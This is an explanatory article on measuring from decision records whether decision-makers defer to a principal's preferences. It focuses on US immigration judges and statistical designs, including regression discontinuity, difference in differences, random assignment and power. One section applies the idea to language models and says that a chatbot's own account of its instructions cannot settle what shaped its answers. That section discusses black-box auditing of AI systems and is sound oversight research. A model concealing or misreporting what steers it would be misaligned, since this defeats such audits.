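# Detecting from outputs whether decision-makers follow their principal's preferences

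## What does it mean to follow a principal, and why look for it in outputs?

Many decisions about individual cases are made by someone who works under another's authority. An immigration judge answers to the Attorney General, a benefits officer answers to a minister, and a chatbot's answers depend on the company that built it. The principal is the person or body with that authority, and the decision-maker is the judge, official or automated system whose outputs an auditor examines. Researchers want to know whether the decision-maker decides each case on its merits or follows the principal's preferences, and they mainly test this by checking whether the decisions change when the principal changes.

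A hypothetical immigration judge in the United States was appointed by the George W. Bush administration and stayed on under Barack Obama and then Donald Trump. She ordered removal (the legal term for deportation) in 50 of every 100 cases under Bush, 50 under Obama and 64 under Trump. Her record matches a real pattern that Kim and Semet (2020) reported in *An Empirical Study of Political Control over Immigration Adjudication*. They found that Bush's appointees were 22% less likely to order removal under Bush or Obama than under Trump, other things held equal. They add that no study of this type could establish causality.

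Immigration judges are government attorneys, not members of the judicial branch, and the Department of Justice (2007) has described them as subject to the Attorney General's "direction and control". Yet they hold hearings, weigh evidence and have wide discretion. Kim and Semet explain that a judge may refuse asylum even when an applicant meets every statutory condition for it.

### Five explanations for one changed record

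Deference means deciding a case differently because of what the principal wants, when the facts and the law are the same. Suppose the judge grants asylum to one applicant in 2016. In 2018 a second applicant comes with the same history and evidence, under the same law. The judge is deferring if she refuses because she has heard that the Attorney General dislikes such claims. If she judged independently, she would decide by the facts, the rules and her own assessment, and a change in the Attorney General's wishes alone would not affect her decision.

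Agreement means reaching the result the principal wants without being influenced by them. A judge who has always thought such claims weak refuses both applicants, and the new Attorney General is pleased with the refusals but did not influence them. If the judge's views stay the same, agreement cannot explain a rise from 50 to 64. But judges do change their minds, and one who became more sceptical of asylum claims around 2017 for her own reasons would have the same record as one who deferred.

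The law itself may also have changed through a directive, which is an open, binding rule or instruction from a principal with authority to issue it. For example, administrative closure takes an immigration case off the active docket and gives the person temporary relief. In a 2018 ruling, Attorney General Jeff Sessions largely ended immigration judges' power to grant it. A judge who stopped closing cases after that ruling, and ordered removal in some of them, was applying the law at the time.

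Selection is control a principal exercises by choosing, removing or building decision-makers rather than by changing how existing ones decide. The New York Times investigation *Immigration judges are purged as Trump speeds deportations* gives an example from Trump's second term. Judges the administration later fired had granted asylum to 46% of applicants, compared with 15% for judges who kept their jobs and roughly 6% for new hires. Replacing enough judges in this way lowers the court's average grant rate even if no individual judge changes how they decide.

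Selection does not directly explain a change in the rulings of a judge who stayed, but it can still mislead researchers. If the department dismisses judges whose rulings do not change, the judges left to study are disproportionately those whose rulings did. A dismissal may also frighten the remaining judges into deferring, so it can cause both selection and deference.

The last factor is the case mix, the kinds of cases that reach a decision-maker in a given period. TRAC, a research project that publishes asylum figures for individual judges, cautions in *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) that denial rates also depend on the types of cases on a judge's docket, whether the applicants are in detention, and often their nationality and whether they have a lawyer. If more people arrive without lawyers, even an independent judge may well order more removals.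 Reporters at The New York Times adjusted for nationality, detention and date of entry, and still found a broad fall in asylum grants, but such adjustments can only cover what the database records. The timing of a fall can also mislead. In data up to August 2025, TRAC found that grant rates were already falling under Joe Biden, with no visible break when Trump took over.

### Why stated reasons and interviews settle little

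The obvious way to find out whether a decision-maker is following its principal's preferences is to ask. American courts tried this in the 1950s, in the case of Joseph Accardi, an Italian who had entered the country illegally in 1932 and wanted the government to suspend his deportation. The Board of Immigration Appeals, whose members the Attorney General could dismiss at will, turned him down. Accardi alleged that the Attorney General had already put him on a confidential list of "unsavory characters" to deport, and that the Justice Department had circulated the list to the Board.

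Board members testified that they had decided freely. The trial judge believed them, but the appeals court concluded that the Attorney General's statements had influenced them unconsciously. In *Shaughnessy v. United States ex rel. Accardi* (1955), the Supreme Court sided with the trial judge. It accepted evidence that the alleged list had never existed and that only one member definitely knew the deportation programme covered Accardi, and it dismissed the idea of subconscious pressure as speculation. Justice Black, in dissent, objected that the finding rested almost entirely on the members' own denials, and that courts should not probe officials' mental processes. The judges all had the same testimony, which could not show whether a member was free of influence or had been influenced without noticing.

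Interviews from this decade have a similar weakness. They are decent evidence that judges felt pressure, but poor evidence of how many cases came out differently. More than two dozen immigration judges described to The New York Times a steady pressure to deport people or risk losing their jobs. One fired judge had read a memo as a call to be friendlier to the government, but a Justice Department spokesman replied that it "does not tell judges to rule in favor of either party". In *Deportations Are Spiking. Judges Say Their Hands Are Being Forced*, by the news outlet NOTUS, a fired judge said that most of her colleagues would do what they needed to keep their jobs. The judges in that article talk about colleagues or human nature, and none describes changing a ruling of their own. Fired judges also have a grievance, serving judges have jobs to protect, and the department has a policy to defend.

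Written reasons do not help much either. Another fired judge, Emmett Soper, told NOTUS that in many cases the same facts could support a grant or a denial. If he is right, a competent lawyer can write sound reasons for either result in such cases, and a reader cannot tell from them why the judge chose one over the other.

That leaves the decisions themselves. Epstein, in *Some Thoughts on the Study of Judicial Behavior*, traces the method to C. Herman Pritchett, a political scientist who in the 1940s began to tally how Supreme Court Justices voted, and with whom, to test whether they followed their own ideological preferences as well as the law. Epstein thinks the data made Pritchett persuasive, since earlier sceptics about judges had offered only examples and anecdotes. She also mentions an older study, in which Charles Grove Haines counted the outcomes of 17,000 prosecutions for public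 drunkenness before 41 New York magistrates. One magistrate dismissed the charges against only one of 566 defendants, while another dismissed 54% of his cases, a gap that could not have been found by reading one ruling at a time.

Counts like these show differences between judges, but they don't by themselves show a principal's influence. To detect that influence, researchers compare the same decision-maker's outputs under two principals (a within-decision-maker comparison).

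### A model with one weight

A simple formula shows what such a comparison can and cannot recover:

decision = case facts + (1 − w) × own view + w × principal's view + noise

Positive numbers favour removal, and the judge orders it when the total is above zero. "Case facts" is the pull of the evidence under the rules in force. "Noise" covers whatever else varies from one hearing to the next, such as a tired judge or a badly prepared lawyer. The weight on the principal, w, runs from 0 for a fully independent judge to 1 for a judge who has completely replaced her own view with the principal's.

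Suppose the facts of a case score +1, the judge's own lenient view scores −2, w is 0.4 and there is no noise. Her first principal is equally lenient, at −2, so the total is 1 + 0.6 × (−2) + 0.4 × (−2) = −1, and the applicant stays. When a strict principal takes office, at +3, the total for the same case becomes 1 + 0.6 × (−2) + 0.4 × 3 = +1, and the judge orders removal. The principal's position moved by 5 and the total moved by 2, so w is 2/5, or 0.4.

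Nobody could have worked that out under the lenient principal alone. The judge and the principal agreed, both at −2, so the total would have been −1 whether w was 0, 0.4 or 1.

A change of principal is not enough by itself either. Suppose the judge is wholly independent (w = 0), and the typical case on her docket moves from +1 to +3 when the principal changes. Her total again goes from −1 to +1. A directive can produce the same shift by changing how the facts count. So can a change in her own view from −2 to 0, or her replacement by a judge whose view was always 0. We can infer w from the shift only if the principal's view changes and everything else stays the same.

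Real records are less obliging than the formula in other ways too:

- Researchers see grants and removals, not totals, and they have no agreed scale for a president's views. A shift of 2 fits a weight of 0.4 and a principal who moved by 5, but it fits a weight of 0.2 and a principal who moved by 10 equally well. Often the most they can establish is that w is above zero.
- Noise swamps single cases. If it has a standard deviation of 4 points, the difference between one case under each principal is uncertain by about 5.7 points, far more than the shift of 2. With 100 cases under each, the uncertainty of the difference in averages drops to about 0.6.
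- Deference changes outcomes mainly in close cases. An applicant whose facts stand at +6 faces removal under both principals, so a docket full of clear cases can hide a large w. An unchanged record is therefore weaker proof of independence than it looks.

### Permitted direction and undeclared influence

A high w is not always a fault, because officials owe obedience to lawful directives. The Code of Federal Regulations, under *Immigration judges* (2024), makes immigration judges the Attorney General's delegates and requires them to exercise independent judgment within limits that include the Attorney General's rulings and written orders. The eCFR's *Executive Office for Immigration Review* (2026), from the online edition of the same rules, allows the director of the office that runs the immigration courts to set priorities and arrange performance appraisals, but generally not to direct the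 result of a case. Broadly, a principal may openly change the rules for everyone, but a manager may not intervene in an individual case.

The Supreme Court made a similar distinction when Accardi's case first came before it, in *United States ex rel. Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954). The Attorney General's own regulations gave the Board discretion, and the Court held that he could not dictate the Board's decisions while those regulations stood, though he was free to review them openly. The majority said that anyone with such discretion, including the Board, must decide "according to his own understanding and conscience". Four Justices dissented. They considered the Board the Attorney General's own staff and the refusal legally his decision, so it did not matter to them whether he had "overinfluenced" the Board. The two sides could therefore have agreed on who had influenced whom and still disagreed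 about whether anything had gone wrong.

Kim and Semet acknowledge that some people may welcome a president's influence over immigration judges because it can make decisions more consistent and help voters' preferences count. They are more troubled by informal pressure, such as a threat to a judge's job, than by formal rule-making.

An auditor who finds deference therefore has to ask whether the influence is permitted and whether the principal has openly declared it. An influence can meet one condition without meeting the other. The second Trump administration instructed immigration judges to stop granting bond to people who had crossed the border illegally. That policy is known, but The New York Times reports that federal judges have repeatedly ruled such detentions unlawful. Three people also told the newspaper that the chief immigration judge's office had sometimes emailed judges to ask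 why they had granted bond. A supervisor may well be entitled to ask, but a judge may take the question as a warning, and no published rule would reveal that to the person in detention. An estimate of w cannot show whether such an email acted as a question or a warning. The auditor has to check how much of the change in decisions the published rules explain.

### Language models and their instructions

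The point is clearer with automated systems, because their makers build them to take instructions. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, produces an answer by computing which words or word fragments are likely to come next, adding one, and repeating the calculation. The calculation depends on a very large set of numbers. The developer sets these through training, which adjusts them until the model's predictions fit an enormous body of text. Further training, on chosen examples or on scores for good and bad answers, can make the model more polite, more cautious or more favourable to some point of view. A system prompt is a standing set of instructions that the operator, the company running the service, places ahead of whatever the user types. Users usually do not see it, and the operator can rewrite it in minutes without changing the numbers.

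A system prompt resembles a directive because it instructs an existing decision-maker, but it often lacks the openness that the definition of a directive requires. Further training is closer to selection, because the developer replaces the decision-maker with a differently built one, sometimes under the same name. Asking the chatbot about its instructions doesn't solve this problem, because its reply is also an output that the same prompt and training can shape.

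Outsiders mostly have to rely on a black-box audit, which uses only a system's inputs and outputs, without access to its code, internal numbers or instructions. An auditor can also do a replay, which nobody can do with judges. This means running the same case through the system again with one thing changed, for instance the same asylum file with one sentence of the system prompt removed. The case facts are identical, and repeated runs can average out the noise. But changing the prompt requires control of it. An auditor without that control has to wait for the operator to change the instructions and compare the answers before and after, much as researchers who study immigration courts have to wait for an election.

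## How is a test built around a change of principal?

Researchers who compare decisions before and after a change of principal first choose which decisions to count, what date to treat as the change, which decision-makers to follow and which features of a case to hold constant. A poor choice can produce a shift unrelated to deference, or hide one that reflects it.

### From a question to an estimate

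The first step is to define an outcome that can be counted. "Harsher" is too vague, and even "ordered removed" leaves some cases unclear, such as an applicant who agrees to leave voluntarily. Hausman, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Executive Control of Agency Adjudication*, counted voluntary departures as removal orders and then repeated the analysis without them. They also saw a problem with Kim and Semet's decision to study only cases that reached a full hearing on the merits. Judges influence which cases get that far, so a judge who began ordering more people removed at short preliminary hearings might look no harsher in a study limited to full hearings.

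Researchers have to choose a date for the change, and there can be several candidates. Donald Trump took office in January 2017, but judges had known the election result since November. Hausman and colleagues also describe a July 2017 memo that discouraged postponements, and rulings by the Attorney General in May, June and August 2018. Researchers who use the inauguration are testing for a response to the new president in general, while those who use June 2018 are testing for a response to one directive. They should state the date and why they chose it before they look at the outcomes.

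The test compares only judges who served both before and after the change of principal, and it adjusts for case mix. Suppose that under the old principal these judges grant asylum to 60% of applicants who have lawyers and 20% of those who don't. Half of the applicants have lawyers, so the judges grant 40% overall. Under the new principal, only 40% of applicants have lawyers. If the judges treated each kind of applicant as before, their grant rate would still fall to 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 20% = 36%. Their actual rate is 30%, because they now grant asylum to 54% of applicants with lawyers and 14% of those without. The change in applicants accounts for 4 points of the 10-point fall, and the judges' lower grant rates for each kind of applicant account for the other 6.

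A regression makes the same adjustment for many judges and many case features at once. It finds the numbers that make an equation fit the recorded decisions as closely as possible. The basic equation is:

Yᵢⱼₜ = αⱼ + β × Afterₜ + γ × Xᵢ + εᵢⱼₜ

- Yᵢⱼₜ is the outcome of case i, which judge j decides at time t. It equals 1 if she grants asylum and 0 if she refuses.
- αⱼ is a separate intercept for each judge. It is her own starting level, the chance that she granted a case with X = 0 under the old principal.
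- Afterₜ equals 0 before the change of principal and 1 after it.
- β is the shift, the average change in the chance of a grant when the judge and the recorded kind of case stay the same.
- Xᵢ stands for the recorded features of the case, and γ for how much each feature raises or lowers the chance of a grant. In the example X is 1 for an applicant with a lawyer and 0 for one without.
- εᵢⱼₜ is the error, which covers everything the record leaves out.

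For the judges in the example, α averages 0.20, γ is 0.40 and β is −0.06. Because each judge has a separate intercept, β is estimated by comparing the same judge's decisions before and after the change of principal. A judge who served under only one principal lacks one side of that comparison, so her leniency cannot affect β. With a single intercept for all judges, β would combine the changes in sitting judges' decisions with the effect of replacing some of them.

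Y is always 0 or 1, so the equation predicts the chance that Y is 1, but a straight-line equation can predict chances below 0 or above 1. Hausman and colleagues compared judges with a straight-line equation, then repeated the comparison with a logit, a curved equation whose predictions stay between 0 and 1.

In the model with one weight, β reflects w multiplied by the distance the principal's view moved. It also includes the effect of anything else that changed at the same time and is missing from X. Adding features to X helps only up to a point, because the judge may have influenced some of them. For example, a judge who wants to please the new Attorney General might stop giving applicants extra time to find a lawyer. More applicants would then appear without one, and adjusting for whether they have lawyers would misattribute part of her deference to the mix of cases. The safest features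 to include are those fixed before the judge first sees the case, such as nationality and date of entry.

### Separating replacement from changed decisions

News reports usually give the rate for the whole court, which can fall a long way even when the rates of the judges who stay change very little. Suppose the judges above, who stay, decide 70% of the court's cases, and new hires take over the other 30% from judges who leave.

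| Judges | Share of cases | Grant rate before | Grant rate after | Part of the overall fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stayers | 70% | 40% | 30% | 7 points |
| Leavers, then new hires | 30% | 60% | 15% | 13.5 points |
| Whole court | 100% | 46% | 25.5% | 20.5 points |

The last column shows each group's fall multiplied by its share of cases, which is 0.7 × 10 = 7 points for the stayers and 0.3 × 45 = 13.5 points for replacement. Replacement accounts for about two thirds of the drop in the court's grant rate. If case mix alone would have lowered the stayers' rate from 40% to 36%, it accounts for 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 of their 7 points. That leaves 4.2 of the original 20.5 points, and deference is only one possible explanation for them.

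In real data, new hires face the changed case mix too, so some of the 13.5 points may not be due to their harshness. If the leavers' rate would also have dropped by 4 points had they stayed, case mix explains another 1.2 points, leaving 12.3 for replacement. New hires' share of cases can also change. The first Trump administration raised the number of immigration judges from 289 to 466 in about three years, according to Hausman and colleagues, and a court that grows that fast sends a larger share of its cases to new hires. If new hires in the example took half the cases instead of 30%, the overall rate would fall another 3 points, to 22.5%, without any judge deciding differently.

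### A jump at a known date

A slow decline and a sudden drop can look the same in a comparison of averages. If stayers' grant rates fall by one point a month for two years, for reasons unrelated to the principal, the average for the second year will be 12 points below the average for the first. A change of principal halfway through would seem to have caused the difference. This matters for immigration courts, where TRAC found that asylum grants were already falling before Trump's second term.

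A regression discontinuity in time deals with steady trends by fitting one line to the outcomes before the date and another to those after it, and then measuring the gap between the lines on the date itself:

Yᵢⱼₜ = αⱼ + β × Afterₜ + δ × Dₜ + θ × (Dₜ × Afterₜ) + γ × Xᵢ + εᵢⱼₜ

Dₜ is the number of days since the change, and is negative before it. The slope of the line is δ before the change and δ + θ afterwards, and β is now the size of the jump at day zero. In the example of the steady decline, δ accounts for the decline, so β is about zero.

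*The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2018) applied this design to bail decisions in Travis County, Texas. On 14 January 2013 the county began scoring most arrested people for their risk of reoffending. Only the information given to judges changed, and the people in charge stayed the same, but the method applies directly to a change of principal. Release without a money bond rose by about 3 to 5 percentage points at the cut-off.

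The design works only if everything else affecting the outcome changes smoothly through the date. Sloan and colleagues could defend this assumption fairly well, because the county had not announced the exact day and hardly anyone could have timed an arrest around it. They found no spike or dip in the number of people booked into jail. They also looked for jumps in features such as age, criminal history and the severity of the charge. Only two of 21 estimates were statistically significant, and both were close to zero. When they combined these features into a predicted outcome for each defendant, they found no jump in the predictions. The main result held when they varied the window around the date between 20 and 660 days. This check matters because a narrow window contains few cases, while the estimate from a wide window depends more on the trend being a straight line.

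A new president is a harder case because everyone knows the date months ahead and a judge has some control over when she rules. A lenient judge might hurry grants through in December and January, which would create a drop afterwards even if her standards never changed. Sloan and colleagues avoided this problem by sorting cases by booking date, which judges could not choose. Immigration researchers could sort by filing date, but this would badly blur the change of principal because cases take so long. Hausman and colleagues found that Central American asylum cases decided in June 2018 had a median length of 930 days, so most had begun under Barack Obama. Researchers could instead drop all decisions made between the election and the first weeks of the new term, but they would then have to extend both lines across a gap with no data.

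The estimate also describes only the days around the change. In Travis County the effect on release lasted about two months, perhaps because judges paid less attention to the scores as the novelty wore off. Deference could instead build up slowly as judges watch what happens to their colleagues. The line would then change slope without a jump, and β could be zero. The design works best for abrupt administrative changes, such as the 2017 revision of an immigration risk tool that *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) studied.

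### Comparison with an unaffected group

Other events may happen on the same date as the change of principal, and any of them could have caused a jump in outputs on that date. Difference in differences addresses this by comparing the change in outputs with the change in a second group, which went through the same events but which the new principal had no particular wish to affect. Baker, Callaway and colleagues call it arguably the most popular quasi-experimental design, meaning one that imitates an experiment using events the researchers did not control (*Difference-in-Differences Designs*, 2026).

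Suppose stayers' grant rate falls from 40% to 30% in the kind of case the new principal cares about, and from 50% to 46% in another kind. The estimated effect is (30 − 40) − (46 − 50) = −6 points. This uses the 4-point fall in the second kind of case as an estimate of how much the rate in the first kind would have fallen without the change of principal.

Sant'Anna and Xu (2023), in *Difference-in-Differences with Compositional Changes*, give the assumptions formally. For a court they come to this:

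- **Parallel trends:** without the new principal, average outcomes in both groups would have moved by the same amount, at least among cases with the same recorded features. The levels may differ, as 40% and 50% do here.
- **No anticipation:** judges did not, on average, respond to the new principal before the date of the change.
- **Overlap:** comparable cases appear in both groups and in both periods. If every applicant in the second group has a lawyer, that group cannot show what would have happened to applicants without one.

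Many standard versions also require that the make-up of each group stays the same over time. Sant'Anna and Xu give the example of an earlier study of Napster, a music-sharing service, and record sales. Early internet users tended to be younger, richer and better educated than later ones, who included more households that would have spent little on music anyway. A comparison that ignored this would have overstated Napster's share of the drop in spending. The make-up of asylum seekers also changes from year to year. Sant'Anna and Xu offer a method that allows for such changes but gives a less precise estimate, and a test that compares its estimate with the standard one.

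Hausman and colleagues studied the Attorney General's ruling of June 2018, which made asylum very hard to get for people fleeing gangs or domestic violence. They compared Central American applicants, many of whom made such claims, with an unaffected group, Chinese applicants, few of whom did. Grant rates showed a sudden break only for Central Americans, so a general change in the courts is an unlikely cause.

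A president who wants more deportations of every kind leaves no obvious group of cases unaffected, unlike a ruling about gang violence. If Chinese applicants are the comparison group and judges become a little stricter with them too in order to please the president, the test subtracts that strictness as though it were unrelated to him, and so underestimates deference. The best comparison group is one whose results the principal neither cares about nor notices, and such a group can be hard to find inside a single agency.

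### Random assignment of cases

Some courts assign cases to judges at random. Judges who draw from the same pool therefore receive the same mix of cases on average, even in features that no database records, such as how convincing an applicant is in person. If their grant rates differ by more than chance can explain, the difference must come from the judges.

The lottery lets us compare how much different judges' grant rates changed between 2016 and 2018. It does not make the two years themselves comparable, because the pool of cases may have changed. Suppose judges on probation and judges with secure posts draw from one pool, and both groups grant 40% of cases before the change of principal. Afterwards, the judges on probation grant 30% and the secure judges 36%. Both groups faced the same change in the pool, so case mix cannot explain the 6-point gap. A difference in job security might,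 but judges on probation are also newer to the job and may respond differently to new rulings.

This works only if cases are assigned to judges at random and researchers count every case under the judge who first received it, even if she later passed it on. They can check that the assignment was random by comparing case features, such as nationality, across judges in the same court and month.

When no one has documented that cases were assigned at random, researchers try to approximate random assignment. To test whether Trump's appointees were harsher than Obama's, Hausman and colleagues compared cases that began in the same month and at the same hearing location, and attributed each case to its first judge. This is weaker than actual random assignment because new judges start with empty dockets and may receive more new cases, which can end quickly in removal if the person fails to appear.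 Still, accounting for place and time removed an apparent gap between the two groups of appointees.

### How many cases, judges and principals are enough

Even a perfect comparison needs enough cases to tell a real shift from luck. Researchers usually fix two error rates beforehand. A 5% threshold means that, when nothing has changed, the test raises a false alarm in 5% of samples. Power of 80% means that the test detects a real shift of the stated size in 80% of samples. For two grant rates p₁ and p₂, the number of cases needed in each period is:

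n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The figure 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and 0.84 from the 80% power. For a fall from 40% to 35%, the square of their sum is 7.84, the bracket is 0.24 + 0.2275 = 0.4675, and the divisor is 0.05² = 0.0025. That gives about 1,470 cases per period. Detecting a fall from 40% to 30% takes only about 350 cases per period, but detecting a fall from 40% to 37.5% takes nearly 6,000.

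The formula assumes that cases are independent, but cases decided by the same judge are not. The intercepts remove whatever is constant about each judge, but a judge may also drift between periods for her own reasons, perhaps after a difficult year or a training course, and this shifts all her cases together. Researchers allow for this by clustering by judge, which means calculating the uncertainty as if each judge's cases partly duplicated one another. The required number of cases rises by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of cases per judge in each period and ρ is the share of the variation that comes from such drift. With 100 cases per judge and a ρ of only 0.01, the requirement roughly doubles, to about 2,900 cases from 29 judges. Adding cases from the same judges helps less and less. At that value of ρ, each judge contributes at most the equivalent of 100 independent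 cases, so a study with fewer than 15 judges cannot reach the target however many cases it collects.

Clustering by judge doesn't account for events that affect all the judges at once. The immigration courts, for example, went through a government shutdown from December 2018 to January 2019 and a steep rise in Central American arrivals at around the same time. If a shock like that coincides with a new principal, it moves every judge's figures, and studying a hundred judges instead of one doesn't help separate its effect from the principal's, because a single change of principal counts as only one observation for this purpose.

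Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025), in *Inference with few treated units*, show that the usual calculations can go badly wrong when few units are treated. They simulated comparisons between 100 untreated units and a few treated ones, using a treatment that had no effect. With one treated unit, a test that should have raised a false alarm 5% of the time did so 84% of the time. With five treated units, it did so 15% of the time. The equation fits a lone treated unit perfectly, so the standard formula leaves out the role of chance in that unit's result. *Cluster-robust inference with a single treated cluster using the t-test* (2025) starts from the same problem, that one treated group gives one estimate, with little to show how uncertain it is. A court system under a new president, compared with other agencies, is a single treated group even if it decides 300,000 cases a year.

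Researchers can estimate the missing uncertainty from how much untreated agencies fluctuate, if they assume that the court fluctuates about as much, or from how much the court fluctuated in the past, if they assume that the past resembles the present. Alvarez and colleagues add that the first approach often needs many untreated units and the second typically needs many earlier periods. More changes of principal would be better than either. A grant rate that falls under one party, recovers under the other and falls again is hard to attribute to a trend or a single shock. But presidents change every four or eight years, and few judges serve through several presidencies.

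### Explaining the shift away

Once researchers have an estimate, they check whether something other than deference could explain it, starting with changes in the law. They can list and date every statute, regulation and binding ruling, then either drop the kinds of case each one governs or test it as a separate event. If grants fall only in cases that a new ruling covers, obedience to the law is the simpler explanation. A fall that also appears in cases with unchanged rules is more suggestive of deference. Hausman and colleagues focus particularly on bond decisions, where the broad legal standard leaves a great deal to the judge. That choice suited the years they studied, but it would suit Trump's second term less well, because the administration has since told judges to stop granting bond to a large group of people.

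The parties to a case also respond to a new principal. In their classic account, *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984), Priest and Klein argued that two sides who expect the same verdict will usually settle to save the cost of a trial, so trials consist mostly of close cases in which the sides disagree about the likely result.

Settlement can hide a real shift in a judge's decisions. In a simple example, 100 disputes are ranked from 1 to 100 by the strength of the plaintiff's case. The judge finds for the plaintiff above 50, and the parties settle everything except disputes 41 to 60, so plaintiffs win 10 of the 20 trials. A new principal then takes office, and the judge raises her threshold to 70. In the first months the same kinds of dispute still come to trial, and plaintiffs lose all 20. Once the lawyers learn the new threshold, they settle everything except disputes 61 to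 80, and plaintiffs again win 10 of 20, even though the judge is much stricter than before. Real litigants are less well informed and often have unequal stakes, so win rates need not return to 50%. Settlement can also create the appearance of a shift if the parties change which disputes they settle while the judge's threshold stays the same.

Immigration courts offer a likely example of a false alarm, a change that could easily be mistaken for deference. In early 2017, just after Trump took office, judges put a smaller share of cases on hold through administrative closure. Hausman and colleagues think this probably happened because Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the agency that argues for removal, decided to oppose closure more often.

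To limit the problem, researchers can count all the cases filed, not only those that reach a ruling, and check whether filings jump at the date of the change. Hausman and colleagues found no jump in asylum applications after the June 2018 ruling. Researchers can also study cases filed before anyone could foresee the new principal. The change cannot have influenced those applicants' decision to file, though they can still withdraw or settle later.

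Unfinished cases mislead because cases that end quickly have different outcomes from cases that end slowly. Suppose that out of every 100 cases, 60 end in removal after six months and 40 end in a grant after thirty months. A researcher who looks one year after a new president takes office will find that every completed case filed in the president's first months ended in removal, even if the judges have changed nothing. The real gap in timing is less extreme but still large, because a judge can order removal when a person misses an early hearing, while a grant usually needs a full hearing that may be years away. Of the roughly 1.2 million cases that Hausman and colleagues examined, 50.3% were still pending in September 2020.

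To make old and new cases comparable, they gave every case the same amount of time. They checked whether the judge had ordered removal within 12 months of the start of the case, and again within 18 months, and kept pending cases in the count. But this measure reflects speed as well as severity. If a new principal demands faster work, more removals will fall within the 12 months even if judges refuse no more people in the end. Reporting the share of cases still open at 12 months alongside the removal rate makes this easier to spot.

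Some outcomes are missing for more ordinary reasons, such as clerical error. Sloan and colleagues had no bond record for roughly 11% of defendants. They checked that the share of missing records did not jump on the date of the change, and that defendants with missing records on either side of that date looked equally likely to be released.

A researcher who searches a chart for the month when decisions "turned", and then looks for a speech or memo to match, will nearly always find something. Twenty independent tests at the 5% threshold have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The best protection is to publish the date, the outcome and the equation before looking at the results. Another is a change-point model, which is given the whole series but not the date of the suspected change, and estimates how likely a break is in each month. Hausman and colleagues used one for the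 June 2018 ruling, so the match between the estimated break and the ruling did not depend on their choice of date.

Researchers can also run the same test on placebo dates, when nothing relevant happened. Sloan and colleagues repeated their analysis for each of 910 days before the real change. About 98% of the placebo estimates for release without a money bond were smaller than the real one. This is good evidence, although neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the 910 estimates contain far less information than 910 independent estimates would.

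Ordinary days are an imperfect placebo for a change of president because a handover disrupts a court in ways unrelated to the new president's preferences. At the start of Trump's first term, asylum grant rates rose for both Central American and Chinese applicants, while the number of asylum decisions dropped. Hausman and colleagues suggest that the handover itself may have caused the drop in decisions. A closer placebo would be a handover between two principals with similar views, such as a new Attorney General under the same president, but there are few such handovers.

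## What have studies of United States immigration judges found?

Immigration judges are probably the best-studied officials who must use their own judgement while answering to a political appointee. Hausman and colleagues put their median tenure at 8.7 years, so researchers can study many of the same judges under two or three administrations.

The data are also unusually good. The Executive Office for Immigration Review, the Justice Department office that runs the courts, publishes records of every removal proceeding since 1951, about 6.5 million cases by June 2019. The records identify the judge and list the person's nationality, language, custody status and lawyer, if any. Kim and Semet add that courts typically assign cases at random among the judges in a city. But the records omit the person's income, family ties, years in the United States and the strength of the evidence, so studies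 that rely on these records alone cannot account for those factors.

### The appointing president and the sitting president

Kim and Semet collected more than 830,000 proceedings that judges decided between January 2001 and June 2019. They kept only cases that reached a merits hearing, where the judge hears the evidence in full, and used the first substantive decision in each. They excluded judges with fewer than 50 cases. They also excluded orders against people who failed to appear, reasoning that judges exercise little discretion in such orders.

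In an analysis that adjusted for more than a dozen features of the cases, judges and courts, the president who appointed a judge did not predict whether she ordered removal. Trump's appointees were no more likely to order it than other presidents' appointees. One reason may be that every administration recruited heavily from the agencies that prosecute noncitizens. About 64% of the judges in the data had worked for the Justice Department, the Department of Homeland Security or its predecessor.

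The president in office at the time of the decision predicted removal only in some circumstances. The main example is that judges appointed by George W. Bush were 22% less likely to order removal under Bush or Obama than under Trump.

"22% less likely" can refer to probabilities or to odds, and Kim and Semet's wording fits both. They used logistic regression, whose coefficients convert directly into odds, meaning the chance of removal divided by the chance of no removal. If the figure refers to probabilities, the hypothetical judge who orders removal in 64 of every 100 cases under Trump would order it in about 50 under Obama, since 0.78 × 64 is about 50. If it refers to odds, her odds under Trump are 64 ÷ 36, or 1.78. Odds 22% lower are 1.39, which means about 58 removals in every 100 cases. The gap between presidents would then be 6 cases in 100 instead of 14.

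The main version of the model does not track individual judges. It compares Bush's appointees as a group across three presidencies, adjusting for recorded traits such as sex, past jobs and years on the bench. Kim and Semet clustered by judge, but clustering changes only the estimated uncertainty. The group's average can therefore rise because some of its members leave. Suppose 50 Bush appointees order removal in 40% of cases and another 50 do so in 60%, with equal caseloads. If 20 of the lenient judges retire before Trump takes office, the group's removal rate rises from 50% to 52.5% even though no judge decides cases differently.

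Kim and Semet partly answered this worry with a second model, which includes a random effect for each judge. A random effect is a baseline that the model pulls towards the average when a judge has few cases. Most judges in these data have many cases, so the model comes close to comparing each judge with herself. This second model fitted the data better than the main one, and Kim and Semet report similar results for the variables they cared about. Retirements are therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap.

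Experience is harder to control for. A Bush appointee had served at most eight years when Bush left office and at least eight when Trump took office, so researchers cannot compare her decisions under the two presidents at the same stage of her career. They have to estimate the effect of experience partly from other judges and assume it applies to her.

The "Trump era" in the model also combines several influences. It runs from January 2017 to June 2019, so it includes Sessions's rulings on administrative closure and asylum. Kim and Semet counted an administrative closure as a case without removal, so obedience to the ruling on closures would by itself raise the removal rate they measured. Their estimate therefore cannot be used to measure deference, though it suits their own purpose, because they define political control broadly enough to include formal rulings.

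They also cite a 2016 doctoral dissertation by Mark Beougher, which found that as presidents became more conservative, conservative judges became 2.2% less likely to grant asylum, but liberal and moderate judges became 1.2% and 3.5% more likely to grant it. If all judges were deferring to the president, all three groups should have become less likely to grant asylum.

### Hiring more judges and hiring harsher ones

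Hausman and colleagues used a wider set of cases to re-examine whether Trump appointed harsher judges than Obama. Among people who were never detained, 73% of Obama's appointees had a lower removal rate than the typical Trump appointee, but this gap disappeared when the researchers compared cases from the same place and month. The estimates were precise enough to make even a 3-point difference unlikely. The same held for bond decisions.

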